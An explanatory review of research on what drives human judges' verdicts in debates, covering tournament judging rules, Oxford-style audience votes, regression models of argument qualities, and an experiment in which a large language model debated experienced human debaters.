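# Which qualities of arguments predict human judges' decisions in debates

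## How debates are judged and how the reasons for a verdict are studied

In a debate, two sides argue for and against a claim, called the motion, and a judge decides which side did better. The judge's choice of winner is the verdict. Judges range from trained adjudicators at student tournaments to live audience members, website visitors and people whom researchers pay to rate debates. What they respond to is an old question in rhetoric. It might be the strength of the case, the speaker's command of the subject, the handling of the other side's points, or simply how the speaker presents the case. Over the past decade, researchers, many of them computational linguists, have looked for the answer in records of real debates. In some recent debates, a debater is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and writes its own arguments.

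### Who gives the verdict

Tournament adjudicators follow written rules. At the annual World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC), each debate has four teams of two speakers, and the judges rank the teams from first to fourth. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023) requires them to set aside their own expertise and views and judge as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would: someone who reads the news closely, lacks specialist knowledge and has no opinion yet on the motion. If a debater names a country as an example without explaining it, a judge who knows the case should still discount it, because the imaginary voter would not have understood. WUDC admits that few real people, if any, resemble this voter. WSDC, the equivalent championship for schools, uses the same standard and gives the win to the team that persuades best "by reasoned argument". Under *Choosing a Winner*, the guidance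 of the American Christian debate league NCFCA, judges instead decide who was most persuasive to them, though they too should set aside their opinions on the topic.

Monash Debaters' *comparing experienced judges and lay judges* reports a 2014 test of whether trained judges vote like ordinary people, held at the HWS Round Robin, a tournament for 16 elite teams. Researchers recruited 40 people with no experience of competitive speaking, gave them half an hour's orientation and seated them in panels of three in the same rooms as the expert panels. They compared the panels' rankings of the four teams in each debate by counting how many of the six possible pairs of teams were ordered differently. Lay and expert panels agreed fairly well, differing on at most one pair in 44% of cases, on two pairs in another 28%, and never on five or six. But the experts also disagreed with one another. In none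 of the 20 preliminary debates did all three experts write down the same ranking before they talked. On a scale where 12 is the greatest possible disagreement within a panel, expert panels averaged 5.9, lay panels 6.5 and random rankings 8.9. The sample was small and the debaters were unusually good, but if experts who heard the same speeches differ this much, a fair part of any single verdict comes from the judge, and no list of the debaters' qualities will predict it perfectly.

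In an Oxford-style debate, audience members say whether they are for the motion, against it or undecided, once before the speeches and again at the end. The side that gains more percentage points wins. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) collected 108 such debates from Intelligence Squared, an American series now called Open to Debate. In 30% of them, the two sides' gains were within 10 percentage points of each other.

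Subtracting the first poll removes most of the advantage of the side that the audience favoured at the start, but it can overcorrect and favour the less popular side. After winning such a vote, Caplan argued in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* that a debater who defends a position nobody holds at the start cannot lose. O'Connell, in *Winning a Debate*, examined 88 debates from the Intelligence Squared series and saw a problem mainly when the opening poll was very one-sided. In seven of the debates, at least 60% of the audience supported the motion at the start, and the side against won six of those.

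O'Connell also scored debates by which side converted the larger share of the undecided and the larger share of its opponent's supporters. This method reversed the official result in six debates. One was a 2018 debate on the dangers of "safe spaces", which began with 57% of the audience for the motion and 25% against. The For side converted 44% of Against's supporters, lost only 26% of its own to Against, and also did better among the undecided. But because For started with more supporters, it lost more people to Against (about 15% of the audience) than it converted from Against (about 11%), and Against officially won.

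Online votes are far more plentiful. On Debate.org, a website where members argued in writing, any member could vote. Voters chose the better debater, or called a tie, on each of four criteria: conduct, spelling and grammar, convincing arguments, and reliable sources. These choices determined each debater's points. *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation* (Durmus and Cardie, 2019) contains 78,376 debates from ten years of the site, along with participant profiles that make it possible to study individual voters. For *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022), researchers selected 6,320 of the debates and 1,131 frequent voters, and tried to predict which side a given voter would award more points. Because voters on the site chose which debates to judge, they are not a random sample of any population.

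Paid raters give researchers more control. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had five independent raters judge each of 100 debates between an LLM and experienced human debaters. Every rater chose a winner and scored the debate from 0 to 100 on eleven qualities, so each rater's scores may help explain that rater's verdict.

### Naming a winner and changing one's mind

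The verdict in a debate is a separate outcome from the stance shift, which is the change in a person's own opinion on the motion between the start and the end of the debate. For example, a judge might support a ban on cars in a city centre at 80 on a scale of 100. The debater against the ban explains carefully how deliveries would fail, and the debater for it never replies. The judge gives the win to the opponent of the ban but still supports it at 80, because she knows of better arguments for it than the ones she has just heard. Another judge might drop from 80 to 70 and still think that the ban's defender won.

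Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' stances generally moved towards the side they had picked as the winner. The arguments may have influenced both the verdicts and the stances, or picking a winner may itself have changed the raters' stances.

In almost every study in this field, it matters whether "winner" means the side that changed more minds or the side that debated better, because the word is used for both. An Oxford-style result is based entirely on the audience's stance shifts, and nobody in the audience has to say who debated better. A tournament ranking ignores the judges' stances by design. Studies of AI debate often record a different outcome. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a factual claim was true. Human judges said whether they thought the claim was true or false,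 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate. A judge who answers this question may well think that the debater on the wrong side argued better.

### The qualities that judges might respond to

Most of the dispute over what wins debates concerns five qualities. Convincingness is how strongly a judge feels that an argument supports its conclusion. It measures an impression, so a false argument can score high. Issue knowledge is how well a debater seems to the judge to know the subject. A rebuttal is an answer to a particular point the opponent made, though WUDC uses the word more loosely for anything that engages directly with the other side's arguments. Clarity is how easily the judge can follow what the debater means, and formality is how much the language resembles a prepared speech rather than ordinary talk.

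Convincingness, issue knowledge, rebuttal and use of evidence are substantive qualities, which concern what the debater argues. Clarity, formality and confidence are presentational qualities, which concern how the debater puts it. The distinction is useful, although the two groups overlap.

Clarity is the most obvious overlap between analysis and style. WUDC does not let judges score the two as separate criteria, because judges cannot be persuaded by a reason they don't understand and should not be persuaded by a powerful sentence that contains no reason. Vague wording leaves the judge unsure what the argument is. NCFCA treats the ballot differently, so a less eloquent debater can win the round and still rank lower in speaker points.

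A judge who calls an argument convincing could be referring to its logical, dialectical or rhetorical quality. *Let's discuss! Quality Dimensions and Annotated Datasets for Computational Argument Quality Assessment* (Ivanova, Huber and Niklaus, 2024) surveys 211 publications and organises them around a widely used scheme with these three headings. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. Dialectical quality depends on whether the argument helps settle the issue and stands up to counter-arguments. Rhetorical quality is the power to persuade a particular audience through the speaker's credibility, emotional appeal, style and arrangement. Persuasiveness was left out of the scheme as a separate item because it was too close to a main heading. Ratings of convincingness raise a similar concern, because asking a judge for one comes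 close to asking for the verdict again.

Issue knowledge is also a matter of appearance, because judges rarely test what a debater knows. They infer it from facts and examples, and perhaps from fluent, assured delivery. Formality is the quality most purely about presentation, while rebuttal is fairly clearly about substance.

### Three ways of finding out what drives a verdict

The simplest way to study the reasons for a verdict is to ask the judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges filled in a questionnaire with free-text questions, including one about any other factors that were important to the decision. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges wrote a justification for their final judgment. Such answers can reveal reasons that nobody had thought to measure, but they are weak evidence of what caused a verdict, because people can report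 only the reasons they notice and are willing to admit. For example, if a tournament's rules forbid marking speakers down for their accents, a judge is unlikely to write that an accent mattered.

Another approach ignores the judges' explanations and looks for what winners have in common. Researchers relate the verdicts either to scores, such as the 0–100 ratings used by Belluzzo and colleagues, or to features of the text that a computer can count. Scores capture what the judge perceived, but a judge who has already settled on a winner may rate that debater higher on everything (the halo effect). Counts avoid this problem but are crude. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a program that relied on repeated words to find ideas that one side introduced and the other took up. Three annotators checked 50 of its results and rejected 13. With either method, winners may also differ from losers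 in some other way that nobody recorded.

An experiment can test whether formal language itself affects verdicts. Ideally, researchers would take a finished debate, rewrite one side's speeches in more formal language while keeping every argument, and show each judge one of the two versions at random. If the verdicts differed by more than chance would explain, formality would be the cause, provided the rewriting had changed nothing else, which is hard to ensure. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) measured readers' stances before and after they read a balanced summary, an emotional argument or a factual argument. All three kinds changed beliefs, especially among people who had started out neutral. But the balanced summaries, which experts wrote for a reference website, differed from the emotional arguments in much more than tone. The readers also weren't judging a debate,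 so the study measured changes in stance rather than verdicts.

### The standard model, with invented numbers

To relate scores to verdicts, researchers commonly use logistic regression. It turns the gaps between two debaters' scores into a probability that one of them wins:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ b_k × (score of A on quality k − score of B on quality k)))

The formula multiplies A's lead over B on each quality k by a weight, b_k, then adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A computer finds the weights that make the judges' actual verdicts most probable.

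As an invented example, suppose that convincingness has a weight of 0.08 per point and formality a weight of 0.01, with both scores running from 0 to 100. If A leads by 10 points on convincingness and the debaters tie on formality, the total is 0.8, and A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. If A leads by 10 points on formality alone, the total is 0.1 and the chance is about 52.5%. A debater who trailed by 10 points on convincingness would need a lead of 80 points on formality to draw even. A second 10 points on convincingness helps A less than the first, raising the chance from 69% to 83%, because probabilities cannot pass 100%.

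Each weight describes the effect of a lead on one quality when debaters are level on all the others. If clarity wins debates by making arguments more convincing, a model that already includes convincingness will give clarity a small weight even though it affects the verdict. A quality with a large weight can also matter little in practice if debaters differ little on it. If they typically differed by 3 points on a quality with a weight of 0.08, the leader on it would win 56% of the time. With a weight of only 0.03 but a typical difference of 20 points, the leader would win 65% of the time.

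Researchers usually check such a model by having it predict winners. Its accuracy should be compared with that of guessing, which is right half the time if the two sides win equally often. Zhang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to all their debates but one, predicted the winner of the one they had left out, and repeated this for every debate. Using features of the conversation, the model was right 63% of the time, 13 points better than guessing, and 65% of the time when the program first selected the most useful features. Using counts of the audience's laughter and applause, it was right 60% of the time.

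The number of debates also matters. Dropping ties left 105 debates, and random guessing on that many would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. So 63% is better than chance, but not by much. The 50% benchmark was fair because the sides had split the wins almost evenly, 52 to 53. If the For side had won 70% of the debates, always answering "For" would have scored 70%, and a model that scored 65% would have done worse than that rule.

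## An experiment that scored eleven qualities in debates between a language model and experienced debaters

Belluzzo and colleagues point out that most research on how well LLMs argue has asked a model for a single message or compared it with people who aren't especially good at arguing. A single message can't show how a model responds when someone attacks its case. In their experiment, one LLM faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates of six turns each, an average of five debates per person.

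The model was Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Meta tuned the "Instruct" version to follow instructions. The model was nearly two years old when Belluzzo and colleagues presented the paper at a conference in Palma in May 2026. Stronger systems have appeared since, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations.

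The five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. A rater who knew that one side was a machine might have scored it lower or higher for that reason alone. Raters could still have guessed this from unusually polished prose.

Raters directly chose the winner of each Oxford-style debate, and the win rate is calculated from those choices. They separately gave their own stance on the motion before and after the debate, but the win rate doesn't use the change in stance.

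In their abstract, Belluzzo and colleagues name six of the eleven qualities: clarity, confidence, formality, convincingness, evidence and originality. The abstract has no results for issue knowledge or rebuttal.

### An almost even split

The LLM won 51.2% of the time. This figure must count individual raters' verdicts, because majority votes in 100 debates would give a whole-number percentage. Five verdicts per debate makes 500, and 51.2% of 500 is 256.

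If the 500 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval around 51.2% would run from about 47% to 56%. But the five people who judge each debate are judging the same speeches, so their verdicts tend to agree, and each additional verdict adds less information than the first. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of raters per debate and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. With five raters and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, and the 500 verdicts provide as much information as about 278 independent ones.

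The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but results from the HWS Round Robin give it some support. The lay panels there disagreed about 27% less than they would have if they had ranked at random, which suggests a similar, modest level of agreement.

The 20 human debaters presumably also differed from one another, which matters for estimating how the LLM would do against other experienced debaters. If the LLM's true chance of winning varied between opponents with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each person debated five times, the multiplier would rise to 2.6. The table gives the interval under each assumption.

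| Assumption about the 500 verdicts | 95% interval for the LLM's win rate |
|---|---|
| All independent | 47–56% |
| Correlation of 0.2 between raters of the same debate | 45–57% |
| The same, and opponents vary in strength | 44–58% |
| All five raters of a debate always agree | 41–61% |

All four intervals include 50%, so the experiment does not show that the LLM was better or worse than its opponents. The results make a large advantage for either side unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. If the LLM's true win rate were 55%, an experiment of this size, with a correlation of 0.2 between raters, would detect that the rate was above 50% only about 40% of the time.

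### Sixth of 21

Belluzzo and colleagues also ranked the 21 debaters by mean performance score. The LLM came sixth, ahead of 15 of the 20 humans, which sounds better than a draw.

The way the score is calculated may partly explain how a debater can rank high on it and still win only half of its debates. If the score averages the qualities that raters marked, a lead on formality raises a debater's rank as much as an equal lead on convincingness. But a judge might notice that one side wrote more formally and ignore it when choosing the winner.

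The ranking is also less precise than the win rate. The LLM's mean comes from all 100 debates, while the typical human's comes from five debates and 25 ratings. If individual ratings of overall performance have a standard deviation of 15 points, and different raters' scores for the same debate again correlate at 0.2, each human's mean would have a standard error of about 4 points, against less than 1 point for the LLM's. Even if all 20 humans had the same true mean and the LLM's was 3 points higher, about five humans would still be expected to rank above it by chance.

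The LLM's sixth place suggests that it scored above a typical debater in this group, which fits its scores on the separate qualities. The ranking is weak evidence that the five people above it were better debaters or that the 15 below it were worse.

### Higher on presentation, level on substance

The LLM generally scored higher than the humans on the presentational qualities, including clarity, confidence and formality. They scored equally on most of the substantive qualities, including convincingness, evidence and originality.

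The raters scored the LLM higher for clear and confident prose but, on average, did not find its arguments more convincing. A halo effect alone would have put the LLM ahead on every quality or on none, so the raters must have separated the qualities to some degree. A weaker halo effect could still have affected every score.

Scores described here as "equal" could still differ slightly. If the gap between the scores that a rater gave the two debaters had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gap over 500 ratings would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, after allowing for the tendency of raters of the same debate to agree. A real difference of 2 points in convincingness could therefore go undetected. If convincingness had the large weight of 0.08 per point used in the earlier invented example, a 2-point difference would move an even contest to 54%.

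The lead on formality may partly reflect how humans produce their words. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) reports an earlier contest between ten human debaters and Agent4Debate, a system in which several LLM agents work together on a case. Software transcribed the humans' speech. An LLM judge called Debatrix, which scores sources, language and argument, gave the humans low marks for language. The researchers thought this might be due to verbal tics, informal phrasing and transcription errors, which have little to do with how well a person argues.

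In that contest, the versions of Agent4Debate built on the strongest models matched or beat the human debaters, according to both Debatrix and human judges. The human judges' rankings varied less across motions of fact, policy and value than Debatrix's did. The researchers interpreted this difference as a sign that the human judges were probably paying more attention to logic and rebuttal. Their separate analysis of debates between the system and people covered only 30 debates. A win rate from 30 independent debates would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the comparison with humans is much less precise than the one in Belluzzo and colleagues' experiment.

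### Stances followed verdicts, whoever won

Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' stances shifted towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether that side was argued by the LLM or a human. Nobody had labelled the LLM's arguments as machine-written, so the result may not hold when raters know the source.

Individual raters may have changed their minds noticeably while the group's average opinion barely moved towards the LLM's side. Suppose that a typical rater moved 5 points towards whichever side she thought had won. With 256 verdicts for the LLM and 244 for the humans, the movements would almost cancel out, and the average shift would be about 0.1 points towards the LLM's positions.

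### Why the averages do not rank the qualities

The LLM scored higher than the debaters on presentation and about the same on substance, but won only about half the time. These averages don't show whether presentation affected the verdicts, and the abstract does not report how well any of the qualities predicted them.

In a hypothetical set of debates, the LLM leads by 10 points on formality every time. On convincingness, it leads by 15 points in half of the debates and trails by 15 in the other half. If judges care only about convincingness, the LLM wins half of its debates. Its average score is higher than its opponents' on formality and equal to theirs on convincingness, even though only convincingness affects the verdict.

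Now suppose that judges do reward formality, and that a 10-point lead would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 62% if nothing else differed. But the LLM also has a weakness that none of the scores measures, perhaps generic examples, which lowers its chance of winning by as much as its formality raises it. It again wins half of its debates, and the averages are the same as before.

To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to look inside the averages, at whether the LLM won more often in the debates where its lead on formality was larger. The logistic model described earlier can do this, with one addition. Every debate in the experiment had the LLM on one side, so the model needs a constant for whatever advantage or disadvantage the LLM had that the scores missed:

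P(LLM wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + Σ b_k × (LLM's score on quality k − human's score on quality k))))

The constant, a, would be negative in the second imaginary case, and formality would keep its positive weight. Without the constant, fitting an even split despite a steady lead on formality would push the weight for formality towards zero.

Even with the constant, the weight for formality would be very uncertain if the LLM led on formality by almost exactly 10 points in every debate. This would be true however much formality mattered, because there would be hardly any debates with a larger or smaller lead to compare. The experiment can better measure the effect of a quality on which the LLM was sometimes well ahead and sometimes well behind.

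A rough calculation shows how precisely 500 verdicts could determine each quality's weight. If the gap between the two debaters on one quality had a standard deviation of 20 points, and that quality were unrelated to the others, its weight would have a margin of error of about 0.012 per point, again assuming a correlation of 0.2 between raters. But scores for different qualities usually rise and fall together. If the other ten scores accounted for 80% of the variation in this one, the margin would grow to about 0.026. That is small enough to distinguish a weight of 0.08 from one of 0.01, but too large to rank weights of 0.05 and 0.03 reliably. A ranking of all eleven qualities from these data would therefore probably be fairly clear at the top and bottom and uncertain in the middle.

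Having five raters per debate also makes it possible to reduce the halo effect. Researchers can predict a rater's verdict from the average scores of the other four, which her general impression of the winner cannot have influenced, instead of from her own. If the others' convincingness scores still predicted her verdict, all five raters were probably responding to something in the debate itself. The weights would be smaller, because the others' impressions are an imperfect guide to hers, but they would be harder to attribute to one rater's preference shaping both her scores and her verdict.

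## Convincingness and the strength of the arguments

Convincingness is probably the best predictor of the verdict among the qualities that judges rate, but it is also the hardest to learn from. In the experiment by Belluzzo and colleagues, the same people scored each debater's convincingness and picked the winner. A rater who gave one side 75 and the other 60 would normally vote for the first. But a judge can find one case more convincing and still vote against it, perhaps because its defender never answered a serious objection. If nearly every rater voted for the side they scored higher, that would show that this rarely happened, but not why the raters found a case convincing or whether its arguments were strong.

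### Two answers from one impression

A halo effect could link convincingness to the verdict even if convincingness had no influence on it. Suppose that a rater forms one overall impression of each debater and votes for the one who impressed her more. She also bases her ratings of convincingness and formality on these impressions, with some random error. The error in the gap between the two debaters' ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points for convincingness and 30 points for formality, because "formal" is a poorer description of a good overall impression. A regression on many such raters would give convincingness nine times the weight of formality, since the weights are inversely proportional to the square of these standard deviations. Neither quality would have affected any votes, and the weights would only measure how closely each question resembled the question of who won.

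Predicting each rater's verdict from the other raters' scores removes the influence of that rater's private impression on the scores. Few datasets of rated arguments allow this, because most publish only one combined label per argument. Only 24 of the 103 datasets reviewed in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) include individual raters' labels.

Even where researchers can run this check, it cannot remove an impression that all the raters share. If a fluent opening speech impresses all five judges of a debate, each judge's convincingness score will predict the others' verdicts because they all responded to the speech's fluency.

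### How clarity can matter with a weight of zero

Fluency and clarity may well affect verdicts by making arguments more convincing. Suppose that 10 extra points of clarity add 5 points of convincingness, that each point of convincingness has a weight of 0.08, and that clarity has no other effect on the judge. If one of two evenly matched debaters becomes 10 points clearer, her score in the logistic formula rises by 5 × 0.08 = 0.4. Her chance of winning rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%.

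A regression that includes both qualities would nevertheless give clarity a weight of about zero, because the clearer of two equally convincing debaters has no advantage. A reader who took that weight as a measure of importance would advise debaters to ignore clarity, and debaters who followed the advice would lose debates they could have won. Without convincingness in the regression, clarity would get a weight of about 0.04, which would reflect the 10-point gain.

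Leaving convincingness out of the model is safe only if clarity makes arguments more convincing. Judges might instead find an argument convincing for other reasons and then remember it as clear, or good preparation might improve both the arguments and the wording. In either case, clarity would predict the verdict on its own and stop predicting it once convincingness entered the model, just as it would if clarity were the cause. But a debater who became clearer without improving anything else would still win 50% of the time. No regression on these two ratings can distinguish the three cases.

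Rewording an argument to change one quality can show whether that quality affects how convincing it is. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness* (2025) used an LLM to rewrite arguments so that they evoked stronger or weaker emotions. It then compared each version with the same third argument to see whether the rewriting changed which argument in the pair was more convincing. Emotion was more likely to help in political debates than in other settings. The same method could be used to test whether clarity adds those 5 points of convincingness. Testing whether the points change a verdict would require a whole debate with an opponent who can reply.

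### Inferring strength from the transcript

Researchers can also avoid relying on the judge's ratings by assessing the strength of arguments from what the debaters said. In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) started from the idea that some topics favour one side however a speaker presents them. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, a speaker for abolition cited a 4.1% error rate in capital convictions and asked whether anyone would accept that rate in flying. An opponent replied that an innocent person is more likely to die in prison under a life sentence than under a death sentence. Both sides discussed the deaths of innocent people, but that topic seems to help abolitionists more.

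The data were 118 Intelligence Squared debates, including most of those that Zhang and colleagues used. "Winning" therefore means moving the audience's opinion. The side for the motion won 60 of the debates.

A program first sorted the sentences of each debate into topics, based on words that tend to occur together. It treated each unbroken run of sentences by one side on one topic as an argument. The average debate had 13.7 topics and 322 arguments. The program then counted features of each argument's language, such as pronouns, emotional words, formal words, hedges and questions. It also measured how many words a debater used on a topic the opponent had just raised.

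Each topic then had a hidden label for each side, either strong or weak, that nobody had supplied. The model keeps separate counts for strong and weak topics. For example, if a debater says "you" three times on a topic where their side is labeled strong, the model adds three only to its count of "you" on strong topics. The two counts have separate weights, so the same habit can help or hurt a debater depending on the label.

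Training began with a guess about which topics were strong for each side. The version that worked best initially labeled a topic as strong for whichever side used it more. The program then looked for the weights that best separated winners from losers given these labels, used those weights to search for better labels, and repeated both steps until the weights settled.

To predict a new debate, the program had the weights but neither the labels nor the result. It searched for the labels, h, that gave the For side its largest possible lead:

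S(For) = max over h of Σ w_k × (For's count of feature k − Against's count of feature k)

It did the same for the Against side and predicted that the side with the higher best score would win. Wang and colleagues tested the model as Zhang and colleagues had tested theirs, by leaving out one debate at a time. They compared it with a standard classifier with the same features but no hidden labels.

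| Features in the model | Linguistic features alone | With hidden topic strength |
|---|---|---|
| Words, pronouns, emotion and other basic counts | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Adding style, meaning and connecting words | 59.3% | 65.3% |
| Adding sentence and argument features | 62.7% | 69.5% |
| Adding responses to the opponent | 66.1% | 73.7% |

The main comparison, 74% against 66%, comes from the final row. The full model got 87 debates right, and the classifier without topic strength got 78.

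Wang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that the content of arguments plays a crucial role in who wins. Content may well be responsible, but the model never assesses the quality of arguments. In a new debate, it infers a topic's strength from the words debaters use when they discuss it. Unlike the simpler classifier, it has information about which sentences belong to the same topic, and it lets a feature's effect vary by topic. The gap could therefore mean that strong material leads debaters to speak in a certain way and also wins votes. It could also mean that wording wins votes by itself, in a pattern too complicated to capture with a single weight per feature.

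Nine debates is also a small gap, though Wang and colleagues report that it is statistically significant. A simple test that counts only the debates on which the two models disagreed would reach the usual 5% threshold if they disagreed on 17 or fewer. The result also depended on the starting guess. When the program began with random labels, accuracy was 67.8%, two debates better than the classifier without topic strength. The 73.7% was the joint best of eight versions tried on the same debates, and the best of several noisy results tends to be a little too high.

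### Words that went with strong arguments

On strong topics, the winning pattern included more use of "we" and "they", more words of sadness and disgust, and more negative sentences. Debaters also chose more formal and concrete words. On weak topics, they more often used "you" and "I", words of joy and trust, and emotionally intense words. They may say "you" to attack the other panellists or appeal directly to the audience, perhaps more often when they have less to say. Some features, including questions and certain hedges, were important on both kinds of topic.

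Weak topics tended to contain more numbers, but the error rate that the abolitionist cited was one of the strong arguments Wang and colleagues used as an illustration. Counting numbers doesn't distinguish one decisive statistic from many irrelevant ones.

The association with formal words can mislead studies of presentation. If debaters speak more formally when they have strong material, formality will predict victory even if no judge cares about it. Conversely, some of a topic's apparent strength may come from the formal language people use to discuss it.

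When winners changed topic, they were also more likely than losers to choose one that was strong for them (61.4% of changes, compared with 53.6%). Debaters changed topic about 1.5 times per turn, and about a third of topics were strong for both sides. In a debate on admitting Syrian refugees to the United States, for example, the For side described how quickly resettled Syrians had found work, while the Against side said that resettling a family in the United States cost about 13 times as much as resettling one closer to Syria. Both were good points about resettlement, which suggests that a "topic" in this model is often too broad to be a single argument.

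### How far the hidden strength is independent of the result

The results about topics need more caution than the predictions. Each prediction came from a model trained without that debate's result, but for the analysis of winners' and losers' topics, Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 118 debates, results included. This model labelled 59.5% of winners' topics strong, compared with 54.5% of losers' topics, a small difference of less than one topic per debate. Its weights and labels were chosen to make winners score higher than losers, so it would tend to label more of the winners' topics strong even if the labels had no connection to real strength. The figures for changes of topic have the same problem.

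Wang and colleagues picked 20 debates at random and hired three annotators to judge the arguments without knowing who had won. The annotators saw the motion, each topic's most common words and what both sides had said about it. For each topic that made sense to them, they rated each side's arguments as strong or weak. All three rated the winners' arguments as strong on more topics than the losers', with averages of 44.4% of topics for winners and 30.1% for losers.

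This 14-point difference is the best evidence in the study that stronger arguments win, because the people who rated strength had no part in the verdict and did not know what it was. The size of the difference is still uncertain. At least two annotators found 54.9% of the 268 topics coherent, which leaves about 147. If these topics were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points. But topics from the same debate share speakers, and a modest similarity between them would widen the margin to about 15 points.

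The annotators also often disagreed about which arguments were strong. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The check prevents the audience's verdict from influencing the ratings, but the annotators read the debaters' actual words, so good wording could still have influenced both the ratings and the verdict.

### The reasons people give

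Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing*, asked people why they found one argument more convincing than another. They paired short comments from debating websites, making 16,927 pairs. Both comments in a pair took the same side of the same question, so that a reader's own opinion would not favour either. Five paid workers judged each pair. Each worker chose the more convincing comment or called a tie, and wrote a sentence explaining the choice. Their instructions were not to judge whether the claim was true.

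The choices were surprisingly consistent. If people find A more convincing than B, and B more convincing than C, they should also prefer A to C, but they may not, especially when different people judge different pairs. After Habernal and Gurevych removed ties and the least reliable answers, an average of about 400 pairs remained for each side of a question. Removing only about 35 of these, or 9%, made the rest fit a consistent ranking, so the convincingness of short comments is not just one reader's momentary impression.

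The explanations were messier. In a second study, *What makes a convincing argument*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) split them into single reasons and had workers sort 26,000 of these using 17 main labels. After cleaning, 9,111 pairs had at least one label. By far the most common label was for arguments that had more reasons, details, facts or examples, or were better reasoned. This is limited evidence that judges preferred substance, because the label combines the amount of support with its quality, so a comment with five poor reasons and a comment with one excellent reason could both receive it.

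Workers also named flaws in the losing comment. Habernal and Gurevych counted 3,710 pairs in which the losing comment had exactly one type of flaw. In 45% of these, the loser was off topic, made no sense or wasn't an argument at all. Poor reasoning or missing facts accounted for 32%, and problems of language and presentation for 23%. Experienced debaters seldom go off topic or talk nonsense, so these proportions would be very different in a tournament.

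One comment shows how much workers' stated reasons can depend on what an argument is compared with. It argued that physical education should be compulsory "cuhz" 112,000 people had died from lack of exercise. It did well against a rambling comment about the children of rich parents, and one worker praised its use of statistics. When it lost to a longer, tidier comment, one worker complained that it had only one fact, and another saw the spelling and "was done reading because that sounds stupid". The bad presentation stopped that worker from weighing the statistic, which is how clarity could affect convincingness despite a weight of zero.

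Habernal and Gurevych found 25 ways in which labels for the same comment could contradict each other, for example when one worker thought it was on topic and another thought it was off topic. To resolve such conflicts, they removed 3,790 reasons. To test the final labels, they showed new workers the original pair with two sets of labels, one of them partly scrambled. Workers picked the real set 82% of the time in the 235 pairs with reliable answers. The labels therefore describe plausible reasons for a choice, but those reasons may not have produced it, because each worker wrote her explanation after she had decided.

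### How the reasons compare with theories of good argument

Experts can rate arguments by the standards of argumentation theory without knowing which comment the crowd preferred. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) organised these standards into 15 dimensions and published ratings of 320 arguments. The three broad dimensions match the headings in Ivanova and colleagues' survey: cogency (logical quality), effectiveness (rhetorical quality) and reasonableness (dialectical quality).

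Many of these arguments came from the comments Habernal and Gurevych had used. In *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (2017), Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues could therefore check for 736 pairs whether the comment the crowd found more convincing also had higher ratings from three experts. They measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the preferred comment always has the higher rating and 0 if it has the higher and lower rating equally often. They also had 102 lay people rate 304 of the arguments on the same dimensions, with ten ratings per argument, and compared these ratings with the experts' using Krippendorff's alpha.

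| Dimension | Link between expert rating and the crowd's preference (tau) | Lay–expert agreement, simple averages (alpha) | Lay–expert agreement, favouring reliable raters (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Reasonableness | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Cogency | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Credibility | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
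| Emotional appeal | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The first column shows that ordinary readers often find convincing what experts consider good argument, at least when comments vary in quality as much as these do. If no ratings tied, a tau of 0.64 would mean that the crowd preferred the comment with the higher expert rating in 82% of pairs. Since the experts and the crowd were different people, the link can't be explained by one person's overall impression of a comment influencing both judgments.

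The column's values for cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness are almost the same, so they don't show whether logic or rhetoric matters more. The values are probably so close because the ratings are correlated. Each expert rated every dimension of an argument, so an expert who liked an argument could have rated it higher on all of them. For instance, when workers said that a comment had insufficient reasoning, the experts' clarity ratings matched that complaint as closely as their relevance ratings did (tau = 0.95 for each). That figure comes from only 11 pairs, but Wachsmuth and colleagues also conclude that some dimensions are hard to separate in practice.

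Length may be another common cause. The comments ranged from 10 to 110 words, and a longer comment has room for more reasons and examples. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth, 2020) reports a length bias in the corpus of expert ratings, which limits what researchers can conclude from the corpus. Arguments by debaters with equal speaking time would differ less in length.

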